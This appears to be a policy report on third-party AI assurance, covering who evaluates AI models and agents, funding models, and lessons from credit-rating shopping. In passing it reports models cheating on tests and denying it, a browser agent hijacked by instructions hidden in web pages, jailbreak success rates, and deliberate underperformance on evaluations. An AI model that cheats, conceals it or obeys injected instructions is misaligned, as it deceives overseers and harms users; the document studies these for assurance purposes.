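# Gaps in third-party AI assurance: what goes unevaluated, who pays, and what fills the gap

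## What third-party assurance is and why a market may not supply it

In third-party AI assurance, a body that neither built nor uses an AI system checks the system, or a company's claims about it, so that other people can rely on the result. Other industries have long had such arrangements. American fire underwriters founded an electrical testing bureau in 1894 that became Underwriters Laboratories, and John Moody published his first bond ratings in 1909 (Dranove and Jin, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, 2010). In AI, the work falls mostly to small non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and academics. Some models get weeks of outside testing before release, but there are coverage gaps, meaning systems and whole kinds of harm for which no evaluation exists that an informed outsider could rely on.

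Authors use different terms for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or an organisation, and "audit" for a systematic examination that gives assurance about either. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for a broader and more constructive review that also covers how people built the system. This report uses "evaluator" for the outside person or organisation in all these cases.

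Assurance differs from a developer's own tests, which are often better informed. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, described internal evaluation as more mature than external evaluation, with better access to the relevant material, but warned that a company may judge itself more forgivingly than an outsider would. Definitions differ on how separate the evaluator must be from the developer. Kim and colleagues require only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would allow another department of the same company to do the work. Brundage and colleagues exclude internal audit departments.

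Testing by contractors is harder to classify. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent) evaluation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same distinction and says that independent evaluators are more numerous and diverse than any contracted team can be. But payment alone cannot mark the boundary, because listed companies also pay their financial auditors. A more useful test is whom the work serves. A contractor who looks for faults so that the developer can fix them is extending the developer's own testing, whereas an evaluator who reports for customers, investors or the public is a third party, though a compromised one if the developer pays.

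Assurance also differs from regulation. A regulator sets rules and can punish a company that breaks them, while an evaluator produces evidence about whether the company has kept them. One institution can do both, as when a government institute tests a model before release. Assurance doesn't require a law, though regulators may find it hard to enforce one without evaluators.

### What a credible evaluation needs

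An outsider has reason to rely on an evaluation if the evaluator had access to the right material, a valid method, the expertise to apply it, independence from the company, funding, and freedom to publish. None of these makes up for the lack of another. For example, a well-funded, expert and independent laboratory cannot evaluate a model it cannot access.

Evaluators' access can range from what any customer sees to model internals, training records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its replies. This is enough to expose some faults, but it can't be used on models that a developer runs only inside the company, and a few weeks of it cannot rule out abilities that emerge only under skilled prompting. Evaluators also need permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that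 developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such work.

A valid method measures what it is meant to measure, under conditions that resemble real use. A test is invalid if its questions have leaked into the training data, or if the model deliberately underperforms. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds that the evaluator must examine the deployed system, including its interface, its operator's policies and its actual users, because a model may behave differently there than when tested alone. A certificate that isn't backed by a valid method can be worse than no certificate. Dranove and Jin cite a 2006 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that websites with a seal from the certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He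 blamed TRUSTe for verifying little before issuing the seal.

Few experts are available to do third-party assurance. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observes that most people who understand the safety of the most capable models work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised outside workforce is a few hundred full-time employees worldwide, with perhaps 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research. A 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations said that no institution, public or private, had yet evaluated frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, at scale.

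An evaluator may lack independence even if its fee does not depend on the verdict. If it hopes for another contract, or just for access to the next model, it has a reason to soften its findings. The risk is greater where developers can choose among evaluators, seek several assessments and use only the favourable one, a practice known as rating shopping.

Someone also has to pay for assurance. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that level, the auditor still takes most of the company's statements on trust. The two highest levels, which would require continuous access, might cost several million dollars a year. For comparison, the think tank Third Way puts the budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $15 million and calls it too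 small to assess models systematically.

Freedom to publish is the requirement that outsiders most easily overlook, because they cannot see when it is missing. Developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts whose terms few outsiders see, and some developers' reports do not name the evaluators. A finding that only the developer reads may well make the product safer, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the product.

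### The unravelling argument

According to a well-known argument, a market should close gaps of this kind by itself. The argument responds to the "lemons problem", which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, all sell at one price, and sellers of good products cannot earn more. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the problem disappears if sellers can prove their quality. Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion that year.

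Grossman gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. The seller can't lie on the label, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and demand redress. If the label says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller does best by printing the true number, even without competition.

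With many sellers, those with the best products prove their quality first and the rest follow in descending order, which is why economists call the process unravelling. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody offers proof, every product sells for 50, so sellers above 50 prove their quality and charge for it. The average quality of the rest is then 25, so their price drops to 25 and sellers between 25 and 50 have a reason to offer proof too. The average then drops to 12.5, and so on, until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain from proof. On this account, voluntary certification would cover nearly the whole market, buyers would infer low quality from a lack of proof, and a law compelling disclosure would be a waste of money.

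Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, several of which look doubtful for AI. Quality has a single dimension, and sellers know their own quality fully, can prove it for free, and do not act strategically towards one another. Buyers are alike, will pay something for any improvement, know how quality is distributed in the market, and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

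### What happens when proof costs money

Suppose certification costs each seller c. A seller of quality q who certifies sells at q and keeps q − c. A seller who does not certify gets a price equal to the average quality of all uncertified sellers. If all sellers with quality below a threshold t stay uncertified, that average is t/2. A seller at the threshold is indifferent between certifying and not certifying, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. Only sellers whose quality is above twice the cost of certification will buy it.

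At c = 20 the threshold is 40. A seller of quality 39 would keep 19 after paying for a certificate but gets 20 without one, so sellers below 40 stay uncertified and buyers cannot tell a product worth 5 from one worth 39. At c = 50 certification disappears, because even the best seller, at 100, would keep only 50 after paying for a certificate, the same as the price of an uncertified product. The range of quality that goes uncertified grows twice as fast as the cost, and a market can lose all certification even though certificates are still available.

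Such a gap is not necessarily a mistake. Uncertified products in the example still sell for their true average value, so buyers as a group do not overpay. Dranove and Jin report Boyan Jovanovic's (1982) finding that when sellers stay silent only because of the cost of disclosure, compulsory disclosure makes society spend too much on proof. Anyone arguing for closing the gap therefore has to show that buyers would choose differently if they knew, that sellers would improve their products, or that somebody outside the transaction gets hurt.

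Beyond the evaluator's fee, AI assurance takes staff time, can delay a release and risks leaking secrets. A fee of half a million dollars is trivial for the largest developers but may be prohibitive for a small company. The expense recurs because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so a developer may have little time to recover what it spent on a certificate. The return also depends on whether buyers act on the certificate. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* ties the value of certification to whether the surrounding institutions can turn it into commercial decisions.

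### Silence, free use and harm to strangers

Cost cannot fully explain why sellers stay silent about quality, because they also do so when proof is cheap. Before a US labelling law took effect, many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. Alan Mathios, whose study Dranove and Jin summarise, found that fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings and that the fattiest lost significant sales once the law forced disclosure. Shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about dressings without a label. Only about half of US health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, published their quality scores through the national accreditor, and some had their quality measured and then told the accreditor to withhold the result. If buyers assume that every silent seller is of average quality, 50 in the example above, then all sellers below 50 gain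 by staying silent even when certification is free.

Buyers of AI do not seem much more suspicious. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants completed a series of decision tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to an AI system from a pool. The experimenters varied the share of bad systems in the pool and what participants could learn about each one. With no information, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them accuracy scores alone helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even with full information, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. No seller in the experiment chose to stay silent, so the experiment does not directly test how people interpret silence. It does suggest that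 the wary, calculating buyer on whom unravelling depends is uncommon, and that good evidence may earn a seller less than it should.

People can also use an evaluation without paying for it. Dranove and Jin cite Erik Durbin's example of restaurant guides, in which a diner who sees a long queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant learns what the guide says without buying it. Similarly, if one bank pays for a careful test of an AI model and then adopts the model, its competitors can infer that the model did well. Each potential customer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and an evaluator who relies on sales to users may earn far less than the evaluation is worth to all of them.

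Harm to strangers is probably the most serious of these problems for AI. Unravelling requires buyers who will pay something for any gain in quality, and a buyer has little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. Thomas Hubbard's work on US smog inspections, also in Dranove and Jin's review, indicates that a garage can win business through a reputation for easy passes, because car owners want the certificate and the pollution harms other people. Similarly, an employer who buys hiring software does not suffer the wrongful rejections, and a programmer who subscribes to a coding model is unlikely to be the victim of a cyberattack that another subscriber carries out with it. Demand for evidence about such harms has to come from someone other than the buyer or seller.

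Two of the other assumptions also matter. The first is that quality has a single dimension. AI systems have many, and publishing scores on some of them can draw effort away from the rest. After the US government began to publish selected measures for nursing homes, one study found no significant improvement on those measures and a decline on the unpublished ones. The second assumption is that developers know the quality of their own systems, which they don't fully. If testing is expensive and a company must publish whatever it finds, it may decide to test less, so a disclosure rule can leave less evidence to disclose.

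### Where gaps should appear, and who could pay

If this reasoning is right, coverage gaps in AI should cluster where access is closed, where methods are immature, and where the people harmed are not the customers. These causes call for different remedies. Funding can support the development of methods or pay for tests that protect people other than the customers, but it will not give evaluators access to a model that its developer keeps closed. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Miranda Bogen et al., Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, as one would expect if evaluators choose work according to who will pay.

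There are six possible payers:

- **Auditee:** the organisation under evaluation hires and pays the evaluator.
- **User:** customers or subscribers pay for information before they buy.
- **Donor:** a foundation or a wealthy individual pays as philanthropy.
- **Government:** taxpayers fund a public evaluator or a contract with a private one.
- **Insurer:** the company that would cover the loss pays to measure the risk.
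- **Pool:** many companies pay into a common fund that no single assessed company controls.

At the start of 2026, AI evaluators got their funding mainly from philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of the year, but did not recommend a specific one because there was so little evidence on how well other ways of choosing and paying auditors work.

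## Which models, agents and risks have been evaluated by outsiders

Surveys give the best picture of who evaluates what, though each covers only part of the field. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish about the social impacts of AI models. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders, all collected between July and October 2025. Annotators scored this material on seven kinds of impact: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. When pairs of annotators separately scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85% of them.

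Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64, but the comparison favors the outsiders. Reuel and colleagues scored every developer report on all seven impacts and gave a zero for any impact the report didn't mention. They found the outside evaluations by searching for studies of each impact, and a study found by searching for "bias" is almost certain to report something about bias. The 2.64 therefore measures how thoroughly outsiders report on the impacts they evaluate, not how often they evaluate them. Counts are a better guide to coverage. In the table below, an outside study of several models counts once for each model.

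| Kind of impact | Developer reports with no evaluation | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

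Sensitive content attracted more outside results than the other six impacts combined, and developers also reported on it most often. The ten interviews Reuel and colleagues held with people at developers suggest why. One interviewee said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do. Another said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. This is roughly what one would expect if companies neglect harms to people other than their customers. But commercial demand doesn't explain the whole pattern, because universities and non-profits have produced hundreds of results on bias that no customer paid for.

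Developers used to report more about their models' environmental impact. The average score on this measure fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The first average covers only four models and the second 11, but the regression analysis also showed a decline. One interviewee said companies reported nothing because the environment had become "a touchy subject". Several companies once published such figures, so technical difficulty cannot be the main reason for their absence.

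Some facts can only come from the developer. An outsider can prompt a model thousands of times and count the slurs, but cannot observe how many people labelled the training data, where they lived or what they earned. Estimating emissions requires knowing how much computing the developer used and where its data centres are. Open weights help a little, because anyone who runs a model can measure the electricity it uses. The survey contains nine outside results on the environmental costs of models from EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases its weights. It contains none for Anthropic's closed models, and none for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's weights are public.

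Reuel and colleagues did not score data provenance, meaning where the training material came from, but they conclude that only developers can report on it authoritatively. Outsiders can sometimes show that a model has memorised a particular text, which proves that the text was in the training data but reveals little about the rest of it.

In their survey, Reuel and colleagues recorded how much detail a report gave and did not judge whether the evaluation was sound, so a report could score 3 even if its method was invalid. They also left out the tests that METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute carry out with developers for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

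### Tested models inside untested agents

Reuel and colleagues looked only at models, not at the products companies build on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers agents, which are products that carry out tasks such as filling in forms or editing files with little supervision. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, general-purpose and either widely searched for or made by a prominent company. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information on each agent from public material, with a cutoff at the end of 2025, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. Developers then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 responses sought contained substantive comments.

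Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party tests of only three agents: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Developers were more willing to let outsiders look for security flaws, and 18 agents had a programme for reporting them.

A missing record doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reports that the firm PacketLabs tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives no method or results.

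Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the models outsiders examine most. This makes evaluation cheaper, because testing one model can reveal a fault that may affect many products. But an agent also has tools, a memory and permissions that the bare model lacks. Perplexity's browser, Comet, acts without further approval once a user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party test of it. But in 2025 security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands. As far as the public record shows, they did this without a contract from Perplexity, but such discoveries depend on someone happening to look.

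It is also unclear who should commission tests of business agents, because the platform's seller cannot foresee every use and the customer who sets up the agent cannot inspect its underlying model. In the index, 66% of the safety fields for business agents had no public information, compared with 44% for chat products. The true gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because the index covers prominent agents and excludes specialised ones and those that companies use only internally.

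### What the UK's assurance firms do

A shortage of firms does not seem to explain the lack of tests, at least in the UK. A government market study published in November 2024 counted 524 firms in the country's AI assurance sector, 84 of which specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies and AI developers that offer assurance alongside other services. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, puts the sector's gross value added at £1 billion in 2024 and cites a government forecast of almost £19 billion by 2035.

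The headline figures do not separate firms that test models from firms that advise on compliance. Imperial College London divides the work into two areas. The first is consulting, training and help with procedures, and the second is technical tools for assessing AI systems. Not all of the second area is third-party testing, because a customer that runs a purchased tool on its own system is doing a first-party test.

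If each worker in the British sector added £200,000 of value a year, a generous assumption, the sector's £1 billion would imply about 5,000 workers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in auditing the most capable models, so nearly all of the British sector must do other work. Some of that work is technical testing of more ordinary systems, such as lending models, rather than compliance advice.

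Lack of access holds testers back. Burges Salmon, a law firm that summarised the 2024 study, lists limited information about new models among the constraints on supply, and customers' poor understanding of AI risks among those on demand. It also quotes the government's finding that the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. In September 2025, the UK's technology department, DSIT, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to professionalise the market. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the plan comprised a consortium, a skills framework, an innovation fund and a study of good practice in sharing information with evaluators. A year later, the computing society BCS was chairing the consortium. These measures may help customers recognise a competent evaluator, but they do not oblige developers to give evaluators access to their records.

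### Chinese and open-weight models

Outsiders can evaluate an open-weight model even if its maker commissions no review, because they can download and run it themselves. Many of the best-known open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers publish little about safety. Of the five agents from Chinese companies in the AI Agent Index, only one had a published safety framework, and none was among the three agents in the index with documented outside tests. Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may do more on safety than they publicly document.

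The US government does some of this work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the American standards agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the most capable Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 capability tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models performed worse than the best American ones and were easier to misuse. With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

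CAISI has since returned to the subject several times. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) published a measure of how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked about them. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to pay for that test. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the most capable models. It also evaluated GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 matched an American model released in February 2026 on cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. It blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models did.

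CAISI has an interest in these results because its mandate includes assessing international competition in AI and foreign influence through AI, and it is the US industry's main point of contact in government. Readers might therefore suspect it of being hard on Chinese products. But its findings on GLM-5.2 were not all negative, since the model appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

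The choice of topics may be a more serious limitation than bias in the results. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, which draws partly on Z.ai's own test results, covers capabilities, security and safeguards. It does not cover unequal treatment of social groups, energy use, labour conditions or the effects of long conversations on vulnerable users. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the findings may not hold for altered copies.

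The least examined Chinese models may be the closed ones. Reuel and colleagues' data contain 134 outside results on sensitive content for Alibaba, whose ten releases in the sample were all open-weight, and two for iFLYTEK, which had three closed models in the sample. Alibaba's models are also much more popular, so the data can't show how much of the difference is due to openness.

### Ratings that developers did not request

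Evaluators can also run some useful tests of closed models with only the access that customers have. Unsolicited ratings, which the company neither requests nor pays for, can cover developers that would never have hired the evaluator and make public results that those developers would have preferred to keep private.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that compares models and contains reports on 78 releases. It uses 17 benchmarks, which the company's own researchers write and run, on subjects ranging from chemical and biological misuse to bias and manipulation.

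*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the cheating test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Four open-weight models fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. The samples are small, so the 4.1% rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between the models that cheated least therefore mean little, but chance cannot explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

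Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models, which is a cheap way to get more skill and persistence than a small staff could supply. In one competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The tracker's coverage is uneven. It has results for 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on cheating, and it has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data, but this also prevents readers from checking them.

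Gray Swan has business ties to companies it rates. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose models it rates. In its test of hidden malicious instructions, attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time. This very poor result is evidence against favouritism, at least in that case.

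Other raters grade the company instead of the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. It also criticised Anthropic for weakening an earlier commitment to pause development under certain conditions, and recommended that it replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones. Such an index can be used to compare companies' promises and identify when they are weakened, but not to establish whether staff follow the written policy. The institute does not depend on developers' fees, but it campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, so it isn't neutral either.

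Raters who rely on public access cannot inspect training data, internal monitoring or records of past incidents. They also cannot test a model before its release, or at all if its developer keeps it for internal use. This is one reason the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI matter.

### Companion chatbots and children

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for reviewing films and games for parents, rates AI products for consumers without being asked by the developers. Its scale runs from minimal to unacceptable risk. In April 2025 it published assessments of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, companion chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or role-play. It made the assessments with Stanford University's Brainstorm lab for mental health. Testers posing as teenagers obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice from the chatbots with little effort, and found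 the age checks easy to get round. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. By September 2025 it had also rated Meta AI unacceptable, Google's Gemini for teenagers high risk and ChatGPT moderate.

The testers used the same products that children use, including the age checks. Testers who steer conversations can show that a harmful reply is possible, but not how often real children receive one or what months of use do to a lonely or depressed child. Answering those questions would require usage records, which the companies hold, or a long study of children who use the products.

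Common Sense Media also has ties to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT it rates. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to produce guidelines and educational material on AI for families. In January 2026 the two backed a joint California ballot proposal on children's use of AI, and OpenAI agreed to help fund the campaign. These ties don't show that ChatGPT received a lenient rating, but parents who compare it with competing products have reason to know about them. A second rater without such ties would make the comparison more convincing.

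### Coverage by system, use and harm

| System, use or harm | Outside evaluation found | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Leading public models: cheating and misuse | UK AI Security Institute tests; Gray Swan tracker | Internal records and training data |
| Models that developers use only internally | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Other developers' internal models |
| Bias and sensitive content | Hundreds of results in the survey by Reuel and colleagues | Less popular models; effects in actual use |
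| Privacy | 162 results in the same survey | Full contents of the training data |
| Energy and emissions | 154 results in the same survey | Computing use and data centre locations that developers do not disclose |
| Data labelling and moderation work | None in the same survey | Pay, conditions and numbers of workers |
| General-purpose agents | Documented tests of three out of 30, according to Staufer and colleagues | Most browser and business agents |
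| Chinese open-weight models | CAISI reports; academic studies | Many social harms; altered copies |
| Chinese closed models | A few academic results | Most risks |
| Companion chatbots for minors | Common Sense Media ratings | Frequency of harm; effects of long use |
| Hospital and hiring tools | Some local tests and legally required audits | Varies by hospital, employer and jurisdiction |

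## Credit rating agencies and the practice of shopping for ratings

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a bond, with AAA the safest. Credit rating agencies provide the longest record of what happens when organisations pay for their own assessment.

For about sixty years, investors paid for credit ratings. John Moody sold his 1909 ratings as a book, and no regulation gave anyone a reason to use them. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that Moody graded most listed railroad bonds and that public information could largely explain his grades. Even so, when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return for holding it.

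Moody's started charging issuers, the companies and public bodies that sell bonds, in 1970. Its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for company bonds in 1974. The economist Lawrence White, who discussed the agencies in Senate testimony in 2009 and an article in 2010, lists several possible causes of this change but considers the question unsettled. One is free-riding, since photocopiers had become common and investors could copy a friend's rating manual instead of buying one. Another is the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, which frightened investors and made issuers more willing to pay to reassure them.

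Regulation also helped. From 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and insurance regulators later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from agencies it officially recognised. That rule came too late to cause the switch, but it entrenched the agencies that had switched. An issuer without a recognised rating lost many potential buyers, and for decades the SEC recognised very few agencies.

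When subscribers paid for ratings, an agency that was too generous or too harsh risked losing customers. An agency that charges issuers can lose a customer immediately by being harsh, while being generous hurts its business only later, if at all. Compulsory ratings further weaken the incentive to be accurate, because a bank that needs AAA bonds to satisfy its regulator can use them even if it doubts the rating.

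### The arithmetic of shopping

Issuers can inflate ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose a bond's true score is 50, and each of two raters independently errs by 10 points, upwards or downwards with equal chance. The issuer sees both reports and publishes only the higher one. Three times in four, at least one rater errs upwards and the issuer publishes 60; otherwise both err downwards and it publishes 40. The published rating therefore averages 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55, although each rater's reports average 50.

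If the raters err by 20 points instead, the published rating averages 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60. With two raters and errors of size e, shopping adds e/2 to the average. The inflation grows with the number of raters. With n raters, the issuer gets a favourable error unless all n err downwards, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the average inflation is e(1 − 2/2ⁿ). Three raters with errors of 10 give an average of 57.5. A developer that privately tests many versions of a model and enters only the best on a public leaderboard benefits in the same way.

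In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why ratings became badly inflated only in the 2000s, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. For most of that period, upgrades were more common than downgrades. They argued that ratings became inflated because the products had become harder to judge.

When a second report costs money, larger rating errors can make it worth buying and so inflate published ratings. Suppose that the issuer in the example seeks a second report only after a disappointing first one, and that the second report costs the equivalent of 15 points. With errors of 10, an unlucky issuer holds a rating of 40 and has an even chance of replacing it with 60. The expected gain is only 10 points, so the issuer doesn't pay for a second report, and published ratings average the true 50. With errors of 20, the unlucky issuer holds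 a 30 and has an even chance of a 70. The expected gain is now 20 points, so the issuer pays, and published ratings average 60. Making the product twice as hard to rate therefore inflates published ratings by an average of 10 points, even though the raters are just as honest.

Investors who understood this could subtract 10 points from every published rating. They would still lose some information, since a bond with reports of 70 and 30 would look the same as one with two 70s, but on average issuers could not overcharge them. Issuers can keep profiting from shopping only if some buyers don't adjust the ratings this way.

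### Trusting investors and competing raters

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; final version 2012) centers on a market with two kinds of investors: sophisticated ones, who know that raters have a conflict of interest, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Such trust can be rational. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the fund's returns, for example, has little reason to investigate.

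In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. The rater gets an imperfect signal of the investment's quality, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rater's report. Since no issuer wants to publish a bad report, the rater earns nothing from an honest bad verdict. The prospect of exposure restrains the rater from lying. If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the rater lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

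A rater that sees a bad signal but reports "good" loses e × p × ρ on average, where e is the probability that the signal is right, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the future profit the rater loses if exposed. It lies when its fee is larger than that expected loss. If the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time and future profits are $10 million, lying costs 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.8 million on average, so a $1 million fee does not justify it. If a boom cuts the default rate to 5%, the expected cost falls to $450,000 and the same fee makes lying profitable. Booms may also bring in more trusting investors, which raises the fee that issuers will pay for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be most inflated during booms.

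In this model, the market works less well with two competing raters than with one over a broad range of conditions, and this is always true in a version with two periods. Investors could learn more from two ratings than from one, but a second rater also gives the issuer another chance of a favourable rating and the option of buying only that one.

### What a monopoly certifier reveals

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) identifies a different defect in monopoly. A monopoly certifier that can choose how much to reveal may prefer to reveal very little.

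In the earlier example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only sellers whose quality is above twice the cost of a certificate buy one. A certifier that reveals exact quality earns the most by charging 25. Half the sellers pay, so it earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market. If it instead gives an identical certificate to anyone who pays, and buyers assume any product without one is worthless, certified products sell for 50, the average quality of the whole market. Every seller will then pay almost 50 to avoid being left out, so the certifier earns nearly four times as much, even though the certificate gives buyers no information about quality. If some products are so bad that buyers would be better off without them, the certifier earns more by rejecting them, because they lower the price of the rest. Lizzeri showed that a monopoly certifier will often reveal only whether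 quality exceeds a minimum standard.

Real certificates often give little detail. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers publish so little, notes that Underwriters Laboratories issues pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, whereas the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. A certifier can also profit from vagueness by leaving some sellers without any information about their own quality. This is the most profitable scheme in the model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), because a seller with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one who never had a result.

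Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, which seems to contradict Bolton and colleagues. But Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule and keep to it. Credit rating agencies make no such commitment, and in the model of Bolton and colleagues the issuer decides whether to publish the report after seeing it. Whether a second evaluator helps may therefore depend on who controls publication.

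### Changes in payment and competition

S&P began charging issuers for ratings in 1974. Moody's already charged them and continued to, so comparing the two agencies is an unusually good test of how payment affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's change, Moody's ratings were higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, the change can't be explained by something that affected both alike, such as a recession.

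The increase was modest, about 20% of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on the average bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The increase alone doesn't show that the later ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, and a general correction would not have followed that pattern.

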